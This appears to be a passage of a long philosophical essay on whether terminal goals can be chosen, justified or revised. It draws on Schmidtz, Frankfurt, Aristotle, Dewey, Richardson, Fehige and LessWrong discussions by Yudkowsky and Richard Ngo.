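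These are rules of thumb, which Schmidtz compares to a stockbroker's advice to buy low and sell high. When they don't favour any one option, he thinks it is rational for Kate to pick something and hope she grows into it. People do the same with ordinary means. A man who needs a car and can't find one that is clearly best will eventually do better to buy any of them than to keep looking.

### Three places to stop

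Kate chose surgery because she wanted a career, and she wanted a career because she wanted something to live for. Schmidtz offers three versions of what comes next.

In the simplest version, he takes the wish for something to live for as given. Kate has then chosen surgery rationally, but her reasons still end in something she has no further reason for, as Hume said they must.

Another version of the argument starts from survival, which people want as a matter of biology. People who have something to live for have a stronger will to survive, which improves their chances of surviving. Anyone who wants to survive therefore has a reason to find things to live for.

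Schmidtz is not content to stop there either, because people's will to survive varies in strength, partly as a result of their own choices. He thinks that a person who finds nothing that her survival is for will gradually lose her commitment to it. This loss would matter to her in a way that many changes of taste would not. If Ulysses expected the Sirens to take away his desire for broccoli, he would shrug and plan to eat something else. If he expected them to take away his desire to survive, he would bind himself to the mast. According to Schmidtz, the desire to survive resists its own extinction in this way and so drives people to find things to live for. Once they have found them, they need to stay alive in order to pursue them. In his final version, survival is therefore a means to the ends it led people to adopt, and the reasons form a circle:

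1. Staying alive allows Kate to pursue surgery.
2. Choosing surgery gave her a career.
3. Having a career gives her something to live for.
4. Having something to live for helps her stay alive.

Kate now has a reason for everything in the circle, including her survival. Schmidtz describes this version as having no "loose ends".

### Does the circle justify anything?

If two strangers vouch for each other, we still have no reason to trust either of them. Schmidtz says his circle is not vicious in this way because its links are empirical claims that could have been false. For example, it might have turned out that having something to live for does nothing to help people survive. He adds that someone who has justified every link has justified the whole chain.

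But the links can all be true of an end that seems not worth having. Imagine a man who devotes himself to a feud with his neighbours. The feud gives him something to live for, which helps keep him alive, and staying alive lets him carry on the feud. If the circle justifies Kate's surgery, it seems to justify his feud too. Each link establishes only that he has a reason for one thing if he has a reason for the next, so the links together don't establish that he has a reason for any of them.

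Schmidtz's reply to the philosopher Bernard Williams partly supports this case. Williams held that there must be "at least one reason for which no further reason is given". Schmidtz thinks this idea comes from picturing reasons as a building, which always rests on its foundations. He suggests that our starting points are more like launching pads, which serve their purpose by being left behind. Kate begins with a bare desire to survive. Later she wants to live a particular kind of life, as a surgeon with a husband she loves, and no longer aims at bare survival. Another basic desire, such as to be happy or to avoid boredom, could have started the process just as well.

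On this reading, the circle extends over time. Kate's desire to survive gave her a reason to look for a career when she was seventeen, and her career gives her a reason to survive at forty. Unlike the two strangers, the two ends do not have to support each other at the same moment.

However, if the seventeen-year-old's desire to survive gave her no reason to look for something to live for, then her choice of surgery was unjustified. If it did give her a reason, then an end that she simply had was enough to justify a choice without the circle. Schmidtz seems to accept that it did; he says that people do not need reasons for ends they never chose, although they do need a reason to reject them. If so, he can answer Williams about the forty-year-old, whose ends need not include any that she merely finds herself with. But he has not shown, and does not claim to have shown, that anyone could start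 reasoning without such an end. He also admits that the argument cannot start for a person who has no desire to live, unless another desire can take its place.

Schmidtz himself adds that he has shown only that terminal goals can be rational as choices, "not as ends per se". The man with the feud is therefore not a counterexample. Perhaps he was lonely and took up the feud because it would give him something to live for, and perhaps it did. His choice would then have been rational in Schmidtz's sense, and we could still think the feud was a bad thing to care about.

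A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) separates these two questions more clearly. An evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You have a good reason to value him, but he is clearly not good in himself. Philosophers call this the "wrong kind of reason" problem and disagree about what it shows. Like the demon's threat, Kate's wish for a career gave her a reason to come to care about surgery, but it was not evidence that surgery is worth caring about.

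### The wish that does not go away

Kate stops trying to settle on a career once she has one, but she may spend her whole life looking for things to live for. If so, perhaps she pursues everything else, including surgery, as a means to that end. Schmidtz takes this objection seriously because his account is meant to explain how people choose terminal goals, and the objection implies that the goals they choose are not terminal.

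He first replies that even this wish can be satisfied. A person can have so much to live for that she should regretfully turn down a project that would otherwise have given her much more. But he doesn't want to rely on this. His main reply concerns what happens when someone loses what she lives for.

Suppose Kate's husband dies in a car accident. Her devotion to him no longer gives her someone to live for. If it had only ever been a means to that, she should now drop it and look for another husband, as she once looked for the first, but she can't. She may remember saying that there were lots of fish in the sea, but she will never see her choice that way again. Schmidtz compares her life to a set of compartments. Her wish for a husband gave one of them a rough shape, and her marriage reshaped it until it fitted only him. With time it may partly return to its old shape.

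Kate's devotion outlasts its usefulness, but that does not quite prove the point. People can keep up a habit long after it has stopped serving its purpose, and a brain that stores the value of a means and seldom recalculates it would do the same. Her unwillingness to accept a substitute is stronger evidence. In *Some Mysteries of Love*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (2000) treats this as a mark of love. He points out that a person who wants to help the poor can help any poor person, but nobody else can take the place of someone we love. If Kate had wanted her husband only as someone to live for, another man who gave her as much to live for would have done just as well.

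Schmidtz also asks why Kate would let herself become so devoted to anyone, given the risk. He answers that this kind of devotion gives her more to live for. Her marriage and career give her so much partly because she no longer cares about them for the sake of what they give her.

He allows that the wish for something to live for may itself be a terminal goal, but it pushes Kate to make choices without guiding them the way her decision to be a surgeon does. Happiness is similar, in his view. A student who says she wants to be a professional philosopher seems to have something to live for, but if she says that all she wants is to be happy, it sounds as though she still needs to find something to live for.

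### Frankfurt on why it is useful to have terminal goals

Schmidtz draws on an earlier essay by Frankfurt, *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992), which describes someone who could do a great deal of good just by pressing a button. Frankfurt says a life in which that was the only meaningful activity would be less meaningful than one devoted to a less valuable end that required complex and varied activity. The value of having an end is therefore not the same as the value of achieving it.

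Frankfurt develops the idea in his 2000 lecture. Philosophers usually assume that value passes only from ends to means. He thinks this overlooks how important it is to us to have terminal goals at all. Without them, no activity would be truly useful, because there would be nothing for it to be useful for, and we would be dreadfully bored. He regards boredom as more than an unpleasant feeling. As it deepens, our attention fades and we stop noticing differences, until we fall asleep. He therefore treats the urge to avoid boredom as a form of self-preservation, in the sense of keeping the mind active rather than keeping the body alive.

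It follows that terminal goals are useful to the person who has them, and useful because they are terminal. If Kate wanted surgery only as a means of avoiding boredom, she would still lack something she cares about for its own sake, which she needs in order to avoid boredom.

Love can look self-serving, since the lover benefits from having someone to love. Frankfurt replies with the example of a man who tells a woman that his love for her makes his life worth living. If she believes him, she is unlikely to conclude that he cares about her only because it makes him feel better. Loving her can make his life worth living only if he cares about her for her own sake. So someone may know that a terminal goal benefits him without pursuing it for that benefit.

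Frankfurt is more doubtful than Schmidtz about choosing terminal goals. In his 1992 essay, he argues that we can't work out what to care about unless we already care about some things. In the lecture, he adds that we don't directly control what we love, and he dismisses the hope that reason could require us to adopt particular ends. He says we can judge whether it is desirable to love something only by reference to other things we love.

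Schmidtz accepts a version of this. He says that most of us simply find ourselves wanting to survive and to be good at what we do, and that we judge possible new ends in light of these. But he adds that the ends we start from can change as people outgrow childhood and their choices shape their characters over the years. Frankfurt also says that our existing cares need not be fixed forever, and that we can sometimes bring about conditions in which we would stop loving something.

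The two therefore differ mainly in emphasis. Kate can choose to go to medical school, but she can't simply choose to love surgery once she is there. People who adopt a terminal goal on purpose do something they hope will lead them to have it, and the attempt may not work.

### Valuing something for its own sake because it is useful

Frankfurt also claims that useful activity can be important to us for its own sake precisely because it is useful. This goes beyond Kate's story, because although Kate adopted surgery for its usefulness to her, that isn't why she values it now. In Frankfurt's claim, usefulness gives the activity its value as an end.

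In *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), Shelly Kagan makes a similar suggestion about objects. His best-known example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation, which he thinks may well be good for its own sake. The pen is much like any other pen of its time, so any such value must come from what Lincoln did with it. Kagan concludes only that we should be open to the possibility that a thing's value for its own sake sometimes depends partly on its usefulness. If it does, he says, the traditional contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value is mistaken.

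The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways a means can be valuable. Its value may simply reflect the value of what it leads to, as with penicillin. Or it may be valuable in its own right because it is a means, whatever the value of what it leads to. For example, a man who never drinks might treasure a beautifully made corkscrew because it draws corks so well. He has no use for an open bottle, so the corkscrew's value to him cannot come from the wine.

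The philosopher Dale Dorsey reaches a related conclusion by analysing usefulness as a disposition. He argues that in certain circumstances a thing can have this kind of value in itself. A sharp knife, for instance, is disposed to cut well even while it lies in a drawer. If Dorsey is right, philosophers who equate value as an end with the value a thing has in itself cannot tell ends from means.

Tucker rejects Kagan's example of the pen, as he does Korsgaard's example of the mink coat. *Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a blog post about his paper, describes one of the standard accounts he relies on, which holds that something is valuable as an end only if it is fitting to care about it for its own sake. If we care about the pen because emancipation was good, we seem to care about it for the sake of emancipation. A less drastic reply to Kagan is open to philosophers who think that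 facts, not objects, have value for their own sake. They could say that we value the fact that Lincoln signed the Proclamation with this pen. The signing is part of that fact, so the fact's value would not depend on anything outside it.

Tucker's answer seems stronger against the pen than against the corkscrew, because the man who never drinks doesn't care about what the corkscrew is for. But as with the coat, a collector may want Lincoln's pen for its own sake whether or not Tucker is right about its value. If she learns that the pen she bought wasn't Lincoln's, she will lose interest in it. That doesn't make the real pen a means to anything, because she has only learned that she doesn't own the thing she wanted.

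### Adopting an end is itself an action

Yudkowsky can accept nearly all of this without giving up his distinction between the utility of outcomes and the expected utility of actions. Going to medical school in the hope of coming to love surgery is an action, and Kate can evaluate it like any other. Suppose that at seventeen she assigns a utility of 10 to a life with something to live for and 0 to a life without it. She thinks she has a 0.7 chance of coming to love surgery if she studies medicine, a 0.4 chance of finding something to live for in the guitar, and a 0.2 chance of finding something if she just waits.

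| Action | Chance of something to live for | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Study medicine | 0.7 | 7 |
| Take up the guitar | 0.4 | 4 |
| Wait | 0.2 | 2 |

At seventeen, Kate's utility function gives no value to surgery itself, only to having something to live for. She studies medicine, and by forty she has a different utility function, which gives a high value to an operation that goes well. She now wants the operation to succeed for its own sake, even though acquiring that goal was originally a means to having something to live for. Neither function treats the same thing as both an outcome and an action.

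Even Schmidtz's circle is compatible with Hume's regress argument, which requires only that at any given time Kate pursues some things without a further reason. The circle gives her a reason for having chosen surgery, but Schmidtz agrees that she pursues surgery for its own sake. If Kate's story is possible, though, he does refute the stronger claim that nobody can have a reason for acquiring one terminal goal and not another.

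The outcomes in the penicillin model would also have to include facts about what Kate will want later, and she would need to decide whether to judge those outcomes by her present goals or her future ones. Schmidtz uses the present ones. For him, a reflectively rational person realises that her preferences will change, and that some changes will serve her current ends better than others. In Kate's case the choice makes little difference, because at seventeen she wants something to live for and at forty she is glad to have found it. It would matter if she cared deeply about her younger brother and expected medical training to make her stop caring about him. As a surgeon, she might be perfectly content, but judged by her goals at seventeen, losing that concern would count against the training.

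## The case that ends are judged by their costs and their fit with one another

Kate took up surgery because she wanted a career, which is a reason outside surgery itself. Philosophers in an older tradition think people reason about ends in a more ordinary way, by working out what an end consists of, what they would have to give up for it, and whether they can have it along with the other things they want.

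### Aristotle's doctor

Much of this tradition goes back to Aristotle, although his well-known remark in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about means and not about ends seems to rule out reasoning about ends. In his examples, a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, an orator about whether to convince, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order.

David Wiggins, Martha Nussbaum, Terence Irwin and John Cooper, among others, think "means" is a misleading translation of Aristotle's Greek. The original phrase covers anything that pertains to an end, which they think includes deciding what the end consists in. Aristotle holds that our ultimate end is *eudaimonia*, or flourishing, and that it consists of goods such as health, friendship, honour and virtue. Someone who wants to flourish therefore has to decide what these goods involve for her. Nussbaum's example is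 a person who decides that one component of health, for her, is running two miles five times a week except in heavy rain. On this reading, when Aristotle says that we don't deliberate about ends, he means only that nobody deliberates about an end while working out how to achieve it. A doctor treating a patient takes the goal of healing for granted, even though he once deliberated about whether to become a doctor.

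Cammack replies that Aristotle meant it literally when he wrote that we deliberate about what pertains to ends, not about ends themselves. If deliberating about what pertains to an end included deciding what the end is, "deliberating about the end" would have no separate meaning, and Aristotle would have had no reason to contrast the two, as he does several times. She also points out that when he asks what flourishing is, he writes of considering, examining, searching for and defining it, but never of deliberating about it. He keeps that word for choices among actions in a person's own power. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, he says that nobody chooses to be healthy, but people do choose to take a walk for the sake of their health.

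Cammack adds that Aristotle seldom calls anything the end of a person. Health is the end of walking and healing is the end of medicine, but a person's own ends are only flourishing and the goods that make it up, and people have these ends by nature. Bad people want these goods too, and their first mistake is in choosing the means. So on Cammack's account, the run that Nussbaum treats as part of someone's end is a means from that person's point of view.

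The evidence about the verbs is hard to explain away, but it matters less than it might seem, because Cammack agrees that people can reason about what flourishing is and denies only that Aristotle would call this deliberation. Both sides therefore think Aristotle held that someone can reason about the content of an end she doesn't want for the sake of anything else. They disagree about whether people choose their ultimate ends. If Cammack is right, Aristotle would say that Kate chose surgery as a means to flourishing but never chose flourishing itself.

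### Dewey's ends-in-view

The American philosopher John Dewey blames Aristotle for a mistaken picture of ends. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he writes that people who believed an acorn grew to become an oak naturally believed human life had a fixed end too. Natural scientists gave up such ends in the seventeenth century, but moralists kept them. Dewey wants to describe the ends people have when they act.

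Dewey thinks an end begins with some difficulty. People have little need to think about ends while their habits work. When something blocks them, they imagine the results of various actions until the thought of one result settles the matter and they act. Dewey calls this result an end-in-view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* describes a woman walking to a lake who comes to a deep ditch. She wonders whether she can jump across and whether there is a log nearby. Eventually she decides to drag a log to the narrowest part and walk over it. She fully understands what her problem was only when she has this plan.

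While she is planning, she may also decide that getting to the lake is less attractive than it seemed. The log is narrow at one end, her balance is bad, and a fall would injure her seriously. A bear on the other side looks hungry. Dewey thinks it would be irrational for her to treat the lake as a fixed end before finding out what she would risk by crossing and what would happen once she was across.

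He also claims that an end-in-view is itself a means. He writes that men threw things and shot before they had targets, and that they set up targets to make shooting more effective and more interesting. Similarly, a sailor uses the thought of a harbour to direct his sailing. Reaching an end also begins further action, as when the sailor arrives and starts doing something else, such as unloading.

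For Dewey, a wish becomes an end only when someone has worked out how it might be achieved with the means available. Until then, he regards it as a fancy. People had long watched birds and imagined flying, but flight became an end only when they had studied how a bird that is heavier than air stays up, and could try to produce the same result.

Dewey therefore accepts the saying that the end justifies the means in one sense. He agrees that only results could justify a means, but he insists on counting all the results. A politician who thinks his country's welfare justifies any measure counts only the consequence he likes. Dewey compares him to someone who holds a finger close to his eye and concludes that it is larger than the mountain behind it.

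### What Dewey denies

Dewey denies that there are ends that exist before anyone acts and that everyone ought to pursue. He also denies that activity stops once someone reaches an end, and that any single end is important enough to justify whatever means achieve it. He thinks no one can sensibly judge an end without considering what it takes to reach it and what follows.

Some readers have thought Dewey also denies that anything is valuable for its own sake. In 1976 Donnie Self accused him of replacing intrinsic values with purely instrumental ones. Burnett (1977), in *Comment on Donnie J. Self's "Inconsistent Presuppositions of Dewey's Pragmatism"*, answered that Self had ignored what Dewey wrote about prizing things and about experiences that complete an activity. Burnett quotes a late essay in which Dewey asks what good a final value would be unless it also had instrumental value. Dewey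 also complains there that philosophers who separate ends from means leave the means with no value of their own.

Other texts support Burnett. In *Educational Values*, a chapter of *Democracy and Education*, Dewey writes that students should at some point enjoy arithmetic for its own sake, just as they enjoy poetry, and that those who never do will also get less use out of it. McDonald, in *Dewey's Theory of Values*, finds two kinds of intrinsic value in Dewey's work. One is a quality that an activity or object has in itself, and the other is the satisfaction that an activity culminates in. McDonald thinks Dewey says little about either because he wants to keep a thing's consequences in view. Sweets, for example, are enjoyable in themselves but rot the teeth.

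Dewey concedes that deliberation eventually reaches "the brute act of holding something dear". Without such attachments a person would have nothing to guide her choice, although she may examine any of them on another occasion. So he accepts that people have terminal goals but rejects the view that those goals are beyond criticism.

### Goals and plans

Dewey describes means and ends as a continuum, distinguished only by their order in time. Critics object that the relation is not symmetrical. The walker drags the log to get to the lake, but she doesn't go to the lake to drag the log. If she then swims, reaching the lake was a means to swimming, but dragging the log was still a means to reaching the lake. The critics add that people do not always value the means as much as the end, and that some means never become part of the end, as scaffolding, unlike bricks, is not part of the finished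 house.

Critics also accuse Dewey of confusing a goal with the plan to reach it. If the log breaks, the walker needs a new plan, but her goal stays the same. People can also have a goal without a plan. For example, many people longed to fly but had no plan for doing it.

Burnett and McDonald show that Dewey did not reduce all value to usefulness, but that does not make means and ends symmetrical. Dewey does not need them to be, because the walker can judge the lake and the log together just by considering what it takes to reach the lake and what follows from using the log.

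The complaint about goals and plans is harder to answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey's "desire" is close to what most people would call an intention or a plan. So he may not be confused, but his conclusions are then mainly about plans. The walker who turns back has given up a plan, but she may want to be at the lake as much as ever, just as the runner who stayed in on an icy morning still wanted a good run. Similarly, the thought of the harbour helps the sailor steer, but that doesn't make being in harbour a means to steering.

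Dewey could reply that the walker does prize the lake less than she did. By prizing he means mostly a tendency to pursue something and take care of it, and McDonald quotes him as saying that the care a person devotes to the means is the measure of how much he values the end. But if prizing is a tendency to act, any cost high enough to stop someone from pursuing a thing reduces, by definition, how much she prizes it. People also want things for their own sake that they have good reason not to pursue, and this definition excludes such wants.

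Dewey's case is stronger in the example of a man buying a suit. He usually cares more about low price and durability than about style, but he needs this suit to interview for a much better-paid job. He may decide that style matters more this time because it will impress employers, or that durability hardly matters because he will wear the suit only once. A decision theorist could say that his ends haven't changed and that he has only reconsidered what this suit is for.

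But Dewey thinks that the man also comes to prize style more. As he compares suits, he becomes more aware of what is attractive about the stylish ones, and he may go on liking them after he has the job. If so, he has acquired a new terminal goal by reasoning about means. This explains how he came to have the goal, but he might still wonder whether it is a good one. Dewey would tell him to live with it for a while and see whether he values the results. The man would then be judging his liking for style by the other things he cares about.

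### Making an end more definite

In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson argues that people can determine their ends rationally, including their final ones. His Harvard dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), describes a method for doing so. People often need to make an end more definite before they can act on it, and he says they should choose the version that gives the best fit among all their ends. Trained perception helps them notice which ends are at stake in a situation. Richardson develops this method from Aristotle's account of practical wisdom and extends it to ultimate ends, which he defines as ends valued solely for their own sake. People who use it need no higher end, such as pleasure, as a common measure, because they compare their ends with one another.

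Suppose a mother wants to be honest with her nine-year-old son and kind to him, each for its own sake. He is going to play the violin in a school concert next week, and he asks her whether he sounds good. He is badly out of tune. She has always thought that honesty means saying what she thinks when asked, and that kindness means not hurting people's feelings, so as she understands them, she can't be both honest and kind in her answer.

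She could weigh the two ends against each other and decide to lie this once, but that would be an ordinary trade-off that leaves both ends unchanged. Instead, she thinks about what each end requires. She often keeps her opinions from colleagues who ask for them, and doesn't feel dishonest. But she would hate to give her son a false belief about something that mattered to him. She also realises that sparing his feelings today may not be kind, because he could be humiliated in front of the whole school next week.

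| End | What she thought it required | What she now thinks it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | Saying what she thinks whenever he asks | Not leaving him with false beliefs about things that matter to him |
| Kindness | Never hurting his feelings | Caring how his life goes, and helping him when the truth is painful |

She tells him that she loved the slow part, which is true, and that several of the high notes were flat. Then she offers to help him practise.

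The new versions guide her in other cases too. A year later, her son asks whether his grandfather is going to get better, and she knows that he isn't. She can no longer tell herself that a comforting lie would be kind. She tells him the truth and stays with him while he cries.

Richardson asks how a person can avoid specifying her ends arbitrarily. The mother could have made honesty and kindness fit together even more neatly, so that they never conflicted, by deciding that honesty means telling the truth except when it hurts. But that definition fits badly with another of her ends. She wants her son to be able to rely on her praise, and he couldn't if she praised him whenever the truth was unwelcome.

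This answer depends on her having other ends. The lonely man who lives for a feud with his neighbours may have hardly any, and if so, his ends fit together very well. Richardson also develops his method along Kantian lines, and Kant held that some ends are obligatory, including other people's happiness. A feud clearly fits badly with that end, but anyone who criticises the man for this is relying on the end being obligatory as well as on fit.

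### Fit and usefulness

The mother kept a form of honesty that fits with kindness. This may seem to imply that she now wants honesty only as a means to kindness.

If honesty were only a means for her, she would accept any substitute with the same effects. Suppose she could tell her son that he played beautifully and arrange for a teacher to correct the flat notes without his noticing. He would play well, feel happy and never find out. If she still minded deceiving him, honesty would be a terminal goal for her, even though she had revised it in light of her goal of being kind.

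Fit also differs from usefulness because it goes both ways. If honesty fits with kindness, kindness fits equally well with honesty, whereas penicillin is a means to recovery without recovery being a means to penicillin. If fitting with an end meant being a means to it, honesty and kindness would each be a means to the other, and we couldn't tell from their fit which one someone wanted for the sake of the other.

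Similarly, a crossword solver becomes more confident of an answer when it shares letters with the answers that cross it, but she doesn't write it in to bring those answers about. The links in Schmidtz's circle of ends, by contrast, are causal. Fit also doesn't add another step to Hume's regress, because the mother can want honesty for no further reason and still have a reason to revise her view of what it requires.

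Sometimes a person fits two ends together by making one part of the other. The mother might decide that telling her son the truth is part of being kind to him. Honesty would then be a constitutive end, as a two-mile run is for someone who wants exercise. She could still want honesty for its own sake.

Because she already cares about honesty, she looks for a version of it that she can keep. A critic might say that she really wants harmony among her ends and keeps honesty as a means to that. But if harmony were all she wanted, she could get it more easily by no longer caring about honesty. Some people do want an orderly life for its own sake, but for them order is one more end that has to fit with the rest.

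Giving up an end because it requires too much sacrifice does not make it a means either. For example, the runner who missed a run to be with her daughter had not been running for her daughter's sake.

### The Humean reply

Followers of Hume can accept that fit differs from usefulness and still deny that the mother reasoned her way to a new end. They can say that she only discovered what she had wanted all along, or gave some of those wants more weight. Fehige (2001) defends a view of this kind in *Instrumentalism*. Instrumentalism is the doctrine that a person's choice of means can be more or less rational, but their ends cannot.

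Fehige defines desires by feelings. Roughly, someone desires a state of affairs if she would be pleased when she fully pictured it while calm, sober and undisturbed. The mother would never have been pleased at the thought of telling her son every opinion she had, so by Fehige's definition she never desired it. She had misdescribed what she wanted, and she noticed this because of the violin.

Fehige also allows for desires that really change. He rejects the charge that people who go by their desires are stuck with the ones they have. A smoker has good reason to get rid of his desire for cigarettes, as does a man whose love will never be returned. People should cultivate desires that are compatible with one another, because then they will have more of what they want. Fehige knows of no other rational guide for changing desires, and he asks for a case in which it is rational to change a desire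 without the prospect of more fulfilment.

Fehige considers cases where a person lacks a desire because she hasn't imagined the thing properly, where a drug has distorted what she wants, and where she has stopped wanting something because she wrongly thinks it impossible. He answers that his definition already deals with these cases, since it depends on how she would feel if she pictured the thing fully and nothing interfered. If dreary circumstances have shaped her desires, he thinks her only reason to change those desires is that she would be better off with different ones, by which he means that more of her desires would be fulfilled.

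On this account, fit among desires is useful because people whose desires fit together can satisfy more of them. This gives people a reason to adopt certain desires, but the mother could still want a gentler kind of honesty for its own sake, just as Kate wants surgery for its own sake.

Fehige's challenge is hard to meet partly because, as he openly says, he can adjust the details of his definition until desire plays the role he wants it to play in rationality. If everything a person would welcome on full reflection counts as something she already desired, no change of mind she reaches by reflection could be a counterexample.

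His account is less convincing where reflection could have gone either way. Suppose that if the boy had asked about his grandfather first, his mother would have settled on a stricter kind of honesty and applied it to the violin too. Suppose also that either kind would have pleased her equally and fit equally well with everything else she wants. Then she had no earlier preference between them to discover. A Humean can rightly point out that she considered only things she already cared about, but those things did not settle how strict her honesty should be. Neither Fehige's standard of fulfilment nor Richardson's standard of fit settles it. She simply has to choose one, as Kate had to when nothing favoured one career over another.

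## The case that no goal is terminal by nature

The mother who rethinks honesty and the student who takes up surgery both have terminal goals, even though they can revise or choose them. But some writers doubt that any goal is terminal by nature. In December 2010, a commenter on the forum LessWrong suggested that the distinction between terminal and instrumental values might be misleading.

The commenter accepts Yudkowsky's point that a person wants to drive to the shop only because she wants chocolate, but says that in real life wanting chocolate depends on other things too. Putting chocolate at the root of a small diagram makes it seem that people's actual goals also have roots, which clever enough philosophers could find.

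### Two goals that support each other

In the commenter's example, a man wants to marry his boyfriend and also wants to make him happy. Marriage would make his boyfriend happy, so the two goals support each other. If the man learns that marriage would make no difference to his boyfriend's happiness, he still wants both. If he learns that his boyfriend would hate being married, he still wants both, but now they conflict.

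Perhaps both goals serve some further goal that the man hasn't discovered, and he could use it to decide what to do. If not, he can only look for a compromise that gives him less of at least one of them. The commenter suggests that all of a person's goals may be linked in this way, as parts of one network. A goal that seems terminal would then be an instrumental goal at the edge of the part of the network we are looking at.

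Some goals that seem terminal turn out to be instrumental. Suppose a man says that he wants to own a house and has no further reason. When he thinks about it, he realises that he wants one because his family moved nine times when he was a child and he never wants to have to move again. A lease for life would suit him just as well, so owning a house was an instrumental goal he had never examined.

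About three years later, someone replied that the marriage example shows only that a person can have several terminal goals. In this reply, as in Yudkowsky's model, the outcome an agent picks (here a whole possible universe) is separate from the steps it takes to get there. The man can balance marriage against happiness without ranking either above the other, and could even describe everything he wants as one large goal of fulfilling his preferences.

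The original commenter accepted nearly all of this, but thought that people often mistake a means for an end because they haven't considered what it is for. In practice, the commenter took "terminal value" to mean an instrumental value that nobody has yet thought about enough to understand.

The reply seems right about the example. Two terminal goals should both survive when the link between them is cut, but nobody keeps wanting penicillin after learning that it cures nothing. The house shows why the remaining doubt should make us careful about any particular goal, but it doesn't follow that every goal would turn out like the house. If every goal did, the man's reasons would have to go on forever or in a circle.

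The claim that wanting chocolate depends on other things is also ambiguous. A woman's liking for chocolate probably depends on how human taste evolved and on what her parents fed her as a child. These things cause her liking, but they aren't goals she eats chocolate to achieve.

The commenter also worried about what follows if people's goals have no common root. Yudkowsky hoped that many people who disagree about means would turn out to share terminal values. If they don't, the commenter thought, we may need an ethics that gives weight to the preferences of beings whose values we don't share. This worry applies even if terminal goals exist, as long as different people's terminal goals conflict.

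### Genes that came first

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, makes a broader argument in *ricraz's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts on LessWrong. He asks readers to imagine sorting genes into instrumental genes, which would help an organism reproduce, and terminal genes, which the organism would pass on for their own sake.

The idea that some genes are terminal makes some accurate predictions, though it sounds silly. The genes that plants use to make chlorophyll seldom change, and neither do the genes that animals use to make ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy. If we call these genes terminal, we should expect other genes to evolve in ways that help pass them on, and they do.

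However, Ngo says there are no terminal genes. Some genes simply evolved first, and later ones evolved to work with them. A plant could do just as well with a replacement for its chlorophyll genes, but evolution is unlikely to produce one without breaking everything that now depends on the originals.

One commenter objected that a species' evolution does not value genes. If anything resembles an agent with goals, it is the individual gene, which can sometimes spread at the expense of other genes in the same organism. The commenter accepted that some genes are older and more fixed than others, but denied that this shows how an agent's values grow.

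This objection limits what the analogy can prove. No gene is terminal for evolution because evolution doesn't want anything, whereas people do. But the analogy does suggest another reason a goal can seem fundamental. The goal may have come early, so that the person's later goals developed around it.

### How a strategy becomes a goal

Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for achieving them. The strategies become goals in their own right, which lead to further strategies, and some of those become goals too.

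Suppose a boy wants his father's approval. His father admires hard work, so the boy works hard at school. He becomes a lawyer, marries another lawyer and makes friends who also work long hours. By the time he is fifty his father has died, but he still values hard work, and his marriage, his friendships and his opinion of himself all depend on it.

A commenter recognised this pattern from personal experience, mostly in childhood, but said it makes false predictions if taken as a complete account of human values. Many people never come to love their jobs, however long they do them, and people come to love many things after trying them once for no particular purpose.

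Both points seem right, and they show that Ngo's account needs a way to predict which strategies become ends in themselves. Experiments would have to show how often this happens. His account also has to start with early values that were not strategies for anything else, and these look very much like terminal goals.

In *Value systematization* (2023), Ngo describes how a person's values can change status when the person comes to see several of them as examples of a simpler, broader value. Physicists' beliefs changed in a similar way when they came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. In a less extreme case, a child who wants to win games becomes an adult who wants to achieve things on a large scale.

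This process involves a tradeoff between simplicity and what Ngo calls conservatism, which means keeping the values one already has. People balance the two differently, and most systematise their moral views far more than their tastes in food.

A terminal goal can become instrumental in this way. For example, someone who values honesty for its own sake may become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its results, and start lying whenever it is useful. The mother in the violin example also reconsidered honesty because of something else she cared about, but she still valued it for its own sake.

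Ngo also describes the opposite process, in which values become narrower. A person who cares about friendship in general may come to care mainly about particular friends, and a person who wants a successful career may come to care about specific ambitions. Something similar happened to Kate, who first wanted a husband and later wanted only the one she had married.

### Why would anyone simplify their values?

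Ngo's post led to a long exchange about why an agent would do this. One commenter argued that if you care about three things for their own sake and find a fourth that sums them up, you have no reason to start caring about the fourth instead. You might use it for quick decisions, but you would keep checking that it still served the original three.

For example, a politician might care only about her friends Alice and Bob, but make the national economy her goal because improving it affects them. Her concern for the economy is still instrumental, however much time she spends on it. The commenter thought that people forget this and gradually come to care about the larger goal for its own sake, but that an ideal agent would never forget which of its goals were terminal.

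Ngo agreed that forgetting probably explains part of what happens, but he thought the main reason was that people's original values leave too many questions open. A man who follows a rule against lying and a rule against hurting people may have no way of deciding what to do when the two conflict. He may not be sure what counts as lying. He can keep both rules and accept that they often fail to guide him, or he can adopt a simpler value that guides him better but may change what he thinks of lying.

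Ngo and the commenter tested this with the artificial example of a man who wants a particular gear in a machine to turn once a minute. The commenter said that learning what the machine was for would give the man no reason to want anything different. Ngo answered that the gear might gradually lose old atoms and gain new ones, so the man could no longer say what counted as the same gear. "The gear that moves the piston" might be easier to define. If the man came to care about that gear instead, he wouldn't mind someone replacing the original with a copy.

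The commenter replied that the man would only have discovered what he had cared about all along. Fehige could make a similar reply about the mother who rethought honesty. The same doubt arises here, because a man who had never thought about replacing the gear may have had no preference to discover.

Another commenter asked why anyone needs to resolve a conflict between values, since people often just follow whichever feeling is stronger. Someone else argued that a person who writes down a simple rule and calls it his values has only described them. If he follows the rule where that description is wrong, he will probably feel bad. Suppose the new utilitarian lies to a friend for the general good and can't sleep that night. His lost sleep suggests that he still wants to be honest for its own sake, whatever he now believes about honesty.

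Ngo agrees that the idea is speculative. If he is right, a goal can be terminal at one time and instrumental at another. The distinction between the two could still be sharp at any given time, and Ngo uses it to describe what happens to honesty.

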